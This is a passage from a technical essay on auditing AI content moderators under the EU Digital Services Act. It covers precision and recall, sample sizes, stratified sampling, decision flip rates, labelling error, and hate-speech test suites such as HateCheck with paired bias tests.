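The template in the Commission's implementing regulation requires both metrics for automated moderation, although Davy thought the regulation had not changed the metrics. Part of Davy's complaint still stands, because reporting the accuracy of human reviewers is optional. When an LLM recommends a removal and a hurried reviewer approves it, the platform might not count the decision as automated, and any error may then be missing from the published rates.

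Cost is the most obvious objection, especially for recall. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a platform has to label about 100,000 random posts to find 100 violations. Doing that in 24 languages takes 2.4 million labels. At a minute each, that is 40,000 hours, or about 24 people working full-time for a year. Meta, which has some 40,000 people working on safety and security, could easily do this. Smaller platforms would struggle, though they could label fewer posts by focusing on the ones most likely to break the rule. Davy points out that large companies already calculate such metrics for internal use.

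In 2019, after experts it had commissioned told it to publish precision and recall, Facebook objected that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures. Such cases complicate its internal figures just as much. A platform could publish how often its labellers disagreed and give separate results for the posts on which they agreed. Meta's tiebreaker hides this disagreement, because a label decided two to one looks as certain as a unanimous one.

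It is harder to prevent platforms from gaming their error rates. A platform can raise precision by removing only the most blatant violations, but its recall should then fall, so there is good reason to require both figures. A platform can also improve its figures by changing its rules. In early 2025, Meta said that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States while the prevalence of violating content had barely changed in most areas. The digital rights organisation SMEX objected that Meta had loosened its rules that January and was now measuring prevalence against the looser version. If the new rules allow an insult that the old rules banned, leaving it up no longer counts as a miss. Labelling one sample under both sets of rules would show how much of the improvement came from the new rules.

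A platform can also improve its figures through its choice of sample, as TikTok's recall suggests, whether or not TikTok intended it. The Commission could make this easier to spot by requiring platforms to publish the four counts behind the percentages: violations removed, violations missed, harmless posts removed and harmless posts left up. Anyone could then recalculate the rates and see whether a platform had tested its moderator on ordinary posts or on posts it had already caught.

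## Drawing a sample that can measure accuracy and consistency

Examiners who don't want to rely on a platform's sample have to draw their own. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this in DSA audits. The auditor picks a systemic risk, draws posts suited to that risk, and has legal coding teams judge each post against a written codebook. The paper does not test the design on a platform, and it leaves open how many posts to draw and how to handle a moderator that changes its answers. An auditor can calculate the answers to both questions.

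### Posts from before and after moderation

Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish between sampling posts as users upload them and sampling posts that are still online after moderation. A sample of uploads shows which violations are common or new on the platform. A sample of posts still online shows what users see, including the violations that moderation missed.

For testing an AI moderator, a sample of uploads is much more useful than a sample of posts that remain online. Uploads, together with the moderator's decisions, give the auditor all four counts behind precision and recall. Wrongful removals can't be found among posts that remain online. A moderator that deleted every joke about burning down a town hall could look flawless in that sample, because the jokes would be gone.

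Anyone can collect both kinds of sample from Bluesky because it publishes one stream of all posts and another of the labels its moderation service applies. Majumdar and colleagues drew their random posts from the full stream. On most other platforms, outsiders need special access to see removed posts, and vetted researchers can request it.

In *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia estimated what share of personal attacks the moderators of six Reddit communities removed. Records of removed comments were incomplete, so they assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack, which makes their recall figures upper limits. The limit for r/politics was 9.9%, which shows that recall was low. For r/legaladvice it was 83.6%, but true recall could be far lower because moderators there also delete many off-topic comments.

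It is also better to draw posts throughout the year and store them immediately. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research which found that about 2% of Twitter posts became unavailable each month during the first year and a half. An auditor who collected a year's posts in December would miss roughly a fifth of those from January. The platform would have removed some of the missing posts, so the remainder would make it look cleaner than it was.

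The risk under study also affects what to collect. A sample about election disinformation has to cover the weeks before the vote. A search for particular hashtags will miss posts that don't use them. The auditor also needs the thread around each post, because a reply can look harmless on its own. Sekwenz and colleagues give the example of "yes, let's do that", written in reply to an antisemitic post. Sorting posts by language also takes care, because a TikTok video can combine German text, French speech and English hashtags.

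### What platforms and auditors disclosed about their samples

Sekwenz and colleagues compared 19 early reports by platforms and auditors and found large differences in how much the reports disclosed. They considered Snapchat's the best of the platforms' own risk assessments. Snapchat draws random samples every day to estimate how much content breaks its rules, with a stated margin of error of ±5%.

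If Snapchat's 5% margin of error means five percentage points, 385 posts are enough, but a result of "1%, give or take five points" would be useless. If it means 5% of the estimated rate, a 1% estimate would have a range of 0.95% to 1.05%, but Wei, Zufall and Jia calculate that Snapchat would have to label about 152,000 random posts.

Other platforms disclosed less. YouTube estimates the share of violations its systems miss from "statistically significant samples", but does not give their size. The phrase is also odd, because statistical significance describes results, not samples. To detect election risks, TikTok concentrated on top-rated videos and high-priority events. This is a sensible way to find harmful videos with large audiences, but it cannot produce an error rate for ordinary videos. Meta mentioned only "continuous testing".

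The audit reports also varied in how they sampled, although the European Commission's rules require auditors to justify the size of their samples and how they drew them. KPMG selected items at random and tested more where it saw higher risk. Deloitte sometimes used statistical sampling and sometimes its own judgement, and referred to mathematical models without naming them. It tested 16 notices in its audit of the fashion retailer Zalando. Even if Zalando had handled all 16 correctly, its true error rate could have been as high as 17%.

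EY was the most explicit about its sample sizes. Its rule was to test at least 15 more items after finding one error in 25. Suppose an auditor passes a control if the first 25 items are clean, or if they contain one error and the next 15 contain none. A control that fails 5% of the time would then pass about 45% of the time, compared with 28% if the auditor required all 25 items to be clean. Allowing a second sample after one error therefore makes the test more lenient, though EY also had other evidence.

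### How many posts to label

To estimate an error rate p within a margin e, the auditor needs a random sample of about

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the auditor expects an error rate near 5% and wants a margin of one percentage point, this gives 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 posts. If each of the 24 official EU languages needs its own figure with the same margin, the total is 43,800. At a minute per post, that is 730 hours of labelling, or 1,460 if two people label everything.

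The auditor has to guess p in advance, so labeling a few hundred posts first makes sense. Meta's estimate implies that about 9% of Facebook removals are wrong. At that rate, the same margin requires about 3,150 removed posts.

An auditor who samples equally from every language must weight the results by each language's share of posts before calculating an overall figure. Otherwise Maltese would count as much as German. With 24 estimates, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the 95% confidence intervals misses the true value. If the results for one language look unusually bad, the auditor should draw a fresh sample in that language before reporting a failure. Even a real difference may arise because people post different things in different languages, so constructed cases are a better test for unequal treatment.

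Sometimes the auditor only wants to show that the error rate is below a limit. If the true error rate were 1%, a random sample of 299 posts would have slightly less than a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99²⁹⁹). So if all 299 decisions are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

The test needs relatively few posts, but a moderator with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail it 78% of the time. The auditor can instead allow one error in 473 posts or two in 628, with the same confidence, but must choose the rule before looking at the results. An auditor who keeps adding posts until the result is acceptable is more likely to pass a moderator that exceeds the limit.

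These calculations assume that the auditor draws each post independently. If the auditor picks a few threads or accounts and takes many posts from each, the posts will resemble one another and provide less information. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measures this effect with maths problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.65 points between samples. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the score varied by 9.24 points, so they gave about as much information as eight independent problems.

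Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, tripled on a reading test once he corrected for several questions sharing a passage. The correction depends on how similarly a model scores on items from the same group. An auditor who needs whole threads for context can still avoid most of the problem by sampling individual posts from across the platform and labelling only those posts.

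### Finding the violations that stayed up

A few thousand removed posts are enough to estimate precision. Recall is harder to estimate because, at a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 random posts contain only about ten violations. If the moderator caught eight of the ten, its true recall could be anywhere between 44% and 97%. Bluesky's recall of 0.12, which rests on about 27 unsafe posts, is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 2% to 29%.

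Wei, Zufall and Jia use two samples to estimate recall, the share of all violations that the moderator removed. A sample of removed posts gives the precision, the share of removals that were correct, from which the auditor can calculate how many violations the moderator removed. A sample of posts that remain online lets the auditor estimate how many it missed. For example, if the moderator removed 5,000 posts, 80% of them correctly, and 1,000 of the million posts still online break the rule, then it removed 4,000 violations and missed 1,000, a recall of 80%.

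Estimating those 1,000 missed violations takes the most labels. Even with 10,000 random labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 380 to 1,620, so recall could be anywhere from 71% to 91%.

Stratified sampling narrows this range. The auditor has a classifier score every post that remains online, divides the posts into groups by score, and takes a random sample from each group. In the following example, 10,000 labels are spread over three groups:

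| Classifier score | Posts online | Violations among them | Posts labelled | Violations found, on average | Posts that each labelled post represents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 980,000 | 200 | 8,200 | 1.7 | 119.5 |
| Medium | 18,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 21.7 | 13.8 |
| High | 2,000 | 500 | 500 | 125 | 4 |

The auditor finds about 148 violations instead of ten, but cannot simply divide 148 by 10,000, because the sample contains far too many high-scoring posts. Each post therefore counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The auditor labelled one in four high-scoring posts, so each violation found there counts as four. Each violation in the low-scoring group counts as about 120:

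estimated violations = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over all violations found

On average this gives the correct total of 1,000. The confidence interval shrinks to about 660–1,340, and the range for recall narrows to 75%–86%, ignoring the smaller uncertainty about precision. A simple random sample would need about 34,000 labels to give intervals this narrow.

For a given number of labels, the most precise estimate comes from dividing them in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. The low-scoring group gets 82% of the labels because it is so large, even though its posts almost never break the rule. There is still about a 19% chance that the auditor finds no violations in that group, in which case the estimate will come out nearer 800. A genuine threat that the classifier scored at only 0.20 would be in this group.

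The auditor does not know the standard deviations in advance, so Wei, Zufall and Jia recommend first labelling a small pilot sample in each group, then adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless post to each group's results. Without this adjustment, a group whose pilot sample contained no violations would get no further labels.

A poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but does not bias it, because people still decide whether each sampled post breaks the rule. The reduction in labels may be smaller in practice than in the example. In a simulation with news comments, Wei, Zufall and Jia cut the number of labels needed by up to half, and in the six Reddit communities they estimated that 15% to 42% fewer labels would be needed.

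*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a related system that Pinterest runs every day. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. This method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Pinterest counts views because it wants to know how often users see violations. For wrongful removals, it makes more sense to count posts, since someone with ten followers has the same right to a correct decision as a celebrity.

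Sampling risky posts too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, and violations made up a fifth of the sample. But the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

Every post must also have some chance of selection. Majumdar and colleagues picked the 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts that most resembled posts the platform had already labelled, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. This works well for finding missed violations, but no weighting can turn the 34.6% into a platform-wide rate, because all other posts had no chance of selection.

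### Estimating the flip rate

So far, each post has had one decision. If an AI moderator can decide the same post differently next time, the auditor has to consider the probability p_i that it removes post i. Two runs disagree if the moderator removes the post and then keeps it, or keeps it and then removes it. Each has a probability of p_i(1 − p_i), so across all posts:

flip rate = 2 × E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

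where E stands for the average. Suppose a tenth of posts are coin tosses, with a removal probability of 0.5, and the moderator always makes the same decision on the rest. The flip rate is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 5%.

The total number of removals can stay nearly constant even when a moderator's decisions on individual posts change from run to run. For example, a moderator might review 10,000 posts, always removing 500, always keeping 8,500 and deciding each of the other 1,000 by a coin toss. It would remove about 1,000 posts on every run, and its removal rate would be between 9.7% and 10.3% in 95% of runs. But its decisions would differ on about 500 posts between any two runs.

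Run totals contain some information about flips. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's omni-moderation service on the same prompts. The service caught an average of 74.1% of the 1,100 harmful ones, and the rate varied by only 0.1 percentage points. If a tenth of the prompts had each had a 50% chance of being caught on each run, the rate would typically have varied by about 0.5 points, so the service probably flipped on few of them. But five totals are too few to estimate variation reliably, and they don't identify the unstable prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that estimates from run totals can be quite inaccurate and recommends using the results for each item.

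With two runs per post, the flip rate is the share of posts that got two different decisions. Measuring it requires no reference labels, so an auditor with access to a test environment can run 100,000 posts twice for little more than the cost of computing. At a flip rate of 5%, the margin of error would be only 0.14 percentage points.

If the auditor runs a post m times and the moderator removes it r times, the estimated flip rate for that post is 2r(m − r) / [m(m − 1)]. For the town-hall post, 14 removals in 20 runs would give 44%, close to the true 42%. Inserting the observed removal share (here 14/20) into the flip-rate formula instead would make little difference with 20 runs, but with two runs it would halve the estimated flip rate on average.

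Two runs cannot show how the instability is spread across posts, however. A flip rate of 5% could also mean that every post has a 2.6% chance of an unusual decision. Users might tolerate a small risk shared by everyone more readily than coin tosses that always fall on, say, posts in dialect. Twenty runs would distinguish these cases, because decisions on the coin-toss posts would split roughly evenly, while a post with a 2.6% chance would get the same decision nearly every time. *The Instability of Safety* found that the stability of models' refusals of harmful requests varied between prompts. Average stability was 0.94 out of 1 even at temperature 1, but 14.3% of the 876 prompts scored below 0.8.

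### When to buy more posts and when to buy more runs

With n random posts and m runs of each, the variance of the estimated removal rate is

Var(p_i) / n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)] / (nm)

Of the total variance, Var(p_i)/n comes from the choice of posts, and the rest comes from chance in the moderator's decisions. More runs reduce only the part due to chance. In the omni-moderation results, the catch rate varied by 0.1 points between runs, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 71.4% to 76.6% because a different set of prompts could have been easier or harder.

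To measure a removal rate, the auditor should always add new posts rather than rerun old ones. New posts don't need labels for this, so running one takes about as much work as rerunning an old one, and it reduces both parts of the variance. The only reason to rerun posts is to measure the flip rate as well.

Measuring an error rate is different because every new post needs an expensive label. The same formula applies if p_i is the probability that the moderator decides post i wrongly. Suppose again that the moderator is equally likely to be right or wrong about a tenth of posts and is always right about the rest. The error rate is 5%, Var(p_i) is 0.0225 and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is 0.025. A margin of one percentage point then requires 1,825 labelled posts with one run per post, but only 961 with ten.

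If a label costs €1 and a run costs one cent, the total falls from about €1,843 to €1,057. The best number of runs is the square root of

(cost of a label / cost of a run) × (E[p_i(1 − p_i)] / Var(p_i))

which is between 10 and 11 here. If the moderator instead always misjudges the same 5% of posts, E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is zero and reruns are a waste of money. A pilot with a few runs per post would show which situation is closer to the truth.

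When an auditor runs the same posts several times, Miller advises averaging the runs of each post and then calculating the standard error across posts. It would be wrong to treat ten runs of 1,825 posts as 18,250 independent observations. In the coin-toss example, that would give a margin of 0.3 points when the true margin is 0.7.

He also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since the auditor would then be testing a different system from the one users face. If the moderator gives its decision in its first token and the auditor can see the token probabilities, the auditor can read p_i directly from one run. This doesn't work for a model that reasons in writing before it decides, because the reasoning can differ from run to run.

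When a platform replaces its AI moderator during the year, the auditor should compare the old and new versions' results post by post on the same sample. This removes much of the noise caused by posts that are hard for both versions. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 tasks, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when he treated their results as separate samples. When he compared them task by task and averaged several runs, 2 to 4 points were enough. The improvement for moderation could be larger or smaller, and the platform must keep the old version so that auditors can measure it.

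### When the labels are wrong

Larger samples do not help if the reference labels are wrong, and for rare violations even tiny labelling errors matter. If labellers recognise a share r of true violations and wrongly mark a share f of harmless posts as violations, a true prevalence θ will appear as

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If labellers catch 90% of violations and wrongly mark only one harmless post in a thousand, they will measure a true prevalence of 0.1% as 0.19%. In the earlier example, they would report about 1,900 missed violations instead of 1,000, and the moderator's recall would appear to be 68% instead of 80%.

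Dobi and colleagues correct for this with a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

This recovers the true 0.1% if the auditor knows f very precisely. If the auditor thought f was 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be only 0.045%. To measure such a small f, experts have to check many posts that the labellers considered harmless or should have, so the correction can cost as much as the original sample.

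A precaution that takes less work is to have experts recheck the labels that most affect the estimate. In the stratified sample, each post mistakenly labelled a violation in the low-scoring group adds about 120 to the estimate, and that group has only a few violation labels to recheck. Pinterest does something similar when its measured prevalence jumps. The auditor should also have some posts labelled harmless rechecked, because correcting only violation labels could only lower the estimate.

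Some labels are contested rather than simply wrong. Sekwenz and colleagues want at least two coders to judge each post, the auditor to report how often they agree, and a supervisory team of experts to settle disagreements. Like Meta's tiebreaker, settling disagreements this way gives each post one label but hides the disagreement. Suppose that in a sample of 1,825 posts, the moderator is clearly wrong on 55 and the coders disagree about another 73. The error rate is 3% if all the contested decisions count as correct and 7% if they all count as wrong. That range is wider than the sampling margin of about one point, so the auditor should publish the range alongside the supervisory team's result.

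LLMs can label far more posts than people can, and Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest an LLM label costs about 95% less than a human one. They compared the two on expert-labeled posts from two policy areas, with a single trained human reviewer as the baseline. In the two areas, a majority vote of three LLM labels came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of the baseline's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, while a majority vote of three human reviewers beat it by 3.4 and 2.7 points. Individual models differed a good deal. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than the single human reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more but also flagged more harmless posts.

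Labels from an LLM are also unstable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variation in LLM labels caused by the items themselves from the variation caused by prompt wording, temperature and choice of model. An auditor who repeats one prompt on one model will see only part of this variation. As with Meta's prevalence estimates, a labeller similar to the moderator may share the moderator's mistakes, so agreement between two LLMs is weaker evidence than it looks.

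The safest way to use LLM labels is therefore to combine them with a random sample of human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this to certify an LLM that classifies toxic comments. An LLM judge checks the classifier's decisions on a large set of comments, and a smaller set with human labels shows how reliable the judge is.

In a simple version for a moderation audit, an LLM might judge the moderator's decisions on 50,000 posts and find an error rate of 4.0%. People judge a random 2,000 of the same posts and find 5.5%, while the LLM found 4.2% on those 2,000. The auditor adds the difference of 1.3 points to the LLM's overall figure and reports 5.3%. If people and the LLM disagreed on 3% of the 2,000 posts, the margin of error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the human labels alone. Adding the 50,000 LLM labels therefore reduces the margin of error about as much as adding 1,300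 human labels would.

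## Test suites for equal treatment of equal cases

A random sample of posts is a poor test of equal treatment, because people post different things about different groups. A test suite is a fixed set of constructed cases with expected outcomes, so the examiner decides how the posts differ. For example, the examiner can take the words "somebody should burn this place down", add a photo of a mosque to one copy and a photo of a church to another, and compare the moderation decisions.

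Constructed cases also cover situations that rarely appear in a sample. For example, an examiner can write 200 posts that quote a slur to condemn it. The examiner also decides the right answers in advance and can leave out cases on which careful people disagree. However, a test suite cannot measure the platform's error rate, because the examiner chose how many cases of each kind to include.

### HateCheck and its successors

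*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers check a program one ability at a time. The researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. From a list of 59 abilities, they kept 29 that they could test with short English texts and clear answers. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless text that looks similar, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". The researchers left out humour because whether a joke is hateful depends too much on value judgements.

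Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled in with seven groups. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 cases. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728.

They then tested two versions of BERT, an older language model, trained on different sets of labelled tweets, and two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the four systems:

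| Cases | BERT, first version | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct threats against a group | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Hateful statements turned harmless by a negation | 13% | 4% | 96% |
| Posts that quote hate to denounce it | 27% | 16% | 80% |
| Slurs that a group uses about itself | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| Template cases about women | 35% | 81% | 23% |
| Template cases about Muslims | 72% | 80% | 28% |
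| All cases | 63% | 77% | 33% |

Perspective caught every direct threat but also flagged 84% of the posts that quoted hate to denounce it, so it would have silenced many people objecting to abuse. One BERT model misjudged cases about women roughly twice as often as cases about other groups. The overall scores reveal neither fault, and they are hard to interpret because a program that called every case hateful would have scored 69%, more than either BERT model. SiftNinja treated the seven groups fairly equally, but only because it missed 91% of the hateful cases. A test of equal treatment therefore needs to include some cases that the moderator should remove.

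Successor suites extended the method to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, but it drops the tests on reclaimed slurs and on innocent words that double as slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia. In one of its test sets, nine fine-tuned models recognised nearly all explicit hate but correctly classified only 25% to 63% of harmless swearing. All nine scores are multiples of one eighth after rounding, so this test probably had only eight cases, which is enough to suggest a weakness but too few to rank the models.

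### Suites for current language models

Newer systems still have some of the old faults. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed much of the hate speech that contained no slurs or group names, and they flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too many replies that challenged hate.

Moderation services also differ widely. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined the names of 125 groups with standard phrases to build more than 1.3 million sentences, and had seven systems score them from 0 to 1. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.97 on Mistral's moderation service but 0.59 on GPT-4o. This gap is hard to interpret because the same score may not mean the same thing in two systems, and a platform can set a different threshold for each. Differences in how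 the systems treat particular kinds of sentence are more informative. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Either approach could be right, depending on the platform's rules.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four recent LLMs from Chinese developers. Each had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, above 95%. To look for unequal treatment, they used only the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups and calculated

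excess error for a group = its error rate − the average error rate of the other six groups on the same templates

For hateful statements about women, the excess was 8.3 percentage points for the model Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech against a group, but it classed the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. Its stated reasons showed this shift on 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. Hy4 also tended to miss a statement and its misspelled variants together, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

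Wang and Song gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gaps for women shrank by less than two points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. A sentence added to clarify a policy can therefore reduce a group's protection, and rerunning a test suite after every prompt edit would reveal this.

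Comparing groups on identical templates also prevented a false accusation of bias. Across all harmless cases, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of the mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points.

The models have still improved considerably since 2020. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 16% of the posts that quoted hate to denounce it, compared with Perspective's 84%. The study does not show how well Meta's or TikTok's moderation systems would do, because they use different models and rules.

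### A paired test, step by step

Suppose an auditor writes 500 pairs of posts that differ only in the group named, A or B, and the moderator decides as follows:

| | Removes version B | Keeps version B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removes version A | 100 | 30 |
| Keeps version A | 12 | 358 |

The moderator treated 458 pairs alike, and these contain no information about which group it treats more strictly. The evidence is in the other 42. If the group made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so about 21 should fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

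(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more only about 0.5%. The moderator therefore removes posts about group A more often. The difference is 18 pairs in 500, or 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 6.1.

An auditor who instead compared the two removal rates (26.0% and 22.4%) as though they came from unrelated posts would probably miss the problem, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

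The precautions for random samples apply here too. Pairs built from a few templates are not independent. Seven groups also give 21 possible comparisons, so the auditor should decide in advance which ones count or confirm a suspicious result with new pairs.

### Why identical texts have to run twice

Some of the 42 mismatches could have occurred because models sometimes change their verdict when the same case is run again, even at temperature 0. Yagubyan found that 2.8% of one model's runs and 7.9% of another's at that setting differed from the model's own majority verdict.

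Random flips do not bias McNemar's test, since they are as likely to affect version A as version B. But the auditor needs to know how common they are to say how many people the moderator treats differently because of their group. Suppose the auditor runs all the texts again and about 20 of the 500 decisions change for each version. About 20 of the 42 mismatches would then have occurred even if the group had stayed the same, so it would be wrong to report that 8.4% of decisions depended on the group named.

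Rerunning identical texts matters even more when the mismatches split evenly. With 21 on each side, McNemar's statistic is zero. If identical texts also get different decisions about 42 times, the mismatches are probably noise. But if that happens only five times, the group makes a difference. The moderator might be stricter about insults to group A and about jokes at the expense of group B, so that the two biases cancel out in the total. The auditor should then test the insults and the jokes separately on new pairs.

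### Many versions of the same complaint

Changing one word tests only one kind of unequal treatment. People also write differently, depending partly on their age and education. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether these differences affect how three AI systems decide complaints about banks and other US financial companies. The systems could choose no remedy, a non-monetary remedy or money.

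Two LLMs, instructed to preserve every fact, each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance and had already tested the design on 2,000 other complaints.

On average, styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people did slightly better, but no gap in the share of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. The differences for individual complaints were larger, and an audit that reported only group averages would have missed most of them. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases, depending on the system. For GPT-5-mini, 23% of complaints received money in some styles and not in others.

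The design depends on the rewrites preserving the facts. Two other LLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, checked a sample of rewrites against the originals for changes that could affect the remedy. To test this check, Priest planted edits that changed the facts, such as an added bank error with a dollar loss. The two models caught 99% and 98% of these.

The two checkers agreed much less on the ordinary rewrites. Claude flagged 3.3% and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.16, barely better than chance. When Priest excluded every flagged rewrite, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so altered facts are unlikely to explain most of the instability. Both checkers may still have missed some subtle changes, since the planted edits they caught were blatant.

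The planted edits also showed that the systems responded to the facts. Their decisions shifted at least 49 times as much when Priest strengthened or weakened a complaint as between any two groups of styles. Without this check, a system that rejected everything would have looked perfectly fair, much as SiftNinja looked even-handed.

Most of this carries over to moderation. An auditor could write the town-hall post in 36 styles and measure the average gap between groups separately from the disagreement between versions of one post. The auditor could also add a version that mentions a time and a can of petrol, to check that the moderator responds to a real threat.

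Rewriting a text without changing the case is harder in moderation than in bank complaints, where the facts are mostly separate from the style, because the wording of a post can itself be the violation. If a rewrite replaces a slur with a polite word, or turns "burn this place down" into "I am disappointed with the council", the moderator should change its decision. The checkers would have to check whether each rewrite keeps everything relevant to the policy, and people who know the dialect should review at least a sample of the rewrites.

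Priest also tested a possible remedy, rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the system decided on it. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, Jev, and did not make decisions on individual complaints measurably more stable. After fixing a bias found with a suite, a platform should therefore run the whole suite again, including the repeated tests of identical texts.

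### When 98% agreement means very little

Auditors often summarise reruns as the share of posts that got the same decision both times. When removals are rare, that share can be very high even if the moderator never removes the same post twice. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts in two runs. It keeps 980 both times, removes ten only in the first run, and removes another ten only in the second. Agreement is 98%, even though every post removed in one run was kept in the other.

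Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement to expect by chance. Each run keeps 99% of the posts, so two unrelated runs would agree on 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%, of them:

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ −0.01

So the runs agree no better than two moderators that each remove ten posts at random.

Some researchers think kappa rates agreement too low when nearly all decisions are the same. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four LLMs judge whether AI-written texts for human resources departments followed their instructions. On one question, whether a headline began with an active verb, repeated verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but a version of kappa for many runs was 0.52. Shergadwala therefore prefers Gwet's AC1, which was 0.996. AC1 assumes that chance agreement arises only when the judge is uncertain. For two runs with two possible decisions, its estimate of chance agreement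 is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of removals.

AC1 is a reasonable choice when the common and the rare verdict matter equally. In moderation, the rare verdict is the one that takes a post down, and AC1 can hide precisely what an auditor needs to know. The following table compares the example with a moderator that also splits on 20 posts but removes another 100 both times:

| | No post removed twice | 100 posts removed twice |
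|---|---:|---:|
| Kept both times | 980 | 880 |
| Different decisions | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Removals repeated on the other run | 0% | 91% |

Unlike AC1, kappa separates the two moderators, but it also depends on the mix of cases. In Priest's audit, the kappa between the two checkers rose from 0.16 to 0.46 when the calculation covered all the material, including the obvious planted edits. An auditor should therefore publish the counts themselves. The share of removals that a second run repeats is also easier to explain to a user than either coefficient.

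### The same decision for different reasons

Shergadwala's main finding is that judges can repeat the same verdict while giving different reasons for it. Agreement on the verdicts averaged over 99% for both factual and subjective questions. To measure how stable the reasons were, Shergadwala grouped the explanations by similarity and calculated the share of the 90 runs in the largest group. When the judges checked whether a text stayed under 200 words, this share was only 19%. A judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and pass the text both times.

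The method makes some reasons look less stable than they are. If a judge calls a text "action-oriented" and cites the word "transform" once and "lead" another time, both reasons may be sound, but the method counts them as different. The inconsistent word counts are more worrying, because most of them must be wrong. An examiner should use ordinary software to count words and match exact phrases, as Shergadwala recommends, and use an LLM only for questions that require judgement.

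The reasons for a decision matter because platforms in the EU have to give them to users. If a moderator removes the town-hall post as a threat on one run and as harassment on another, the decision is the same, but the user may get a different penalty and has to argue a different appeal. When Majumdar and colleagues compared two models on Bluesky posts, the models cited similar rules when they agreed and quite different ones when they disagreed. A suite could therefore record an expected rule for each case as well as an expected decision. Cited rules are also easier to compare than free-text explanations. Even a stable explanation may not describe what caused the decision, because a model can produce a plausible reason afterwards.

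### Expected answers depend on a reading of the rules

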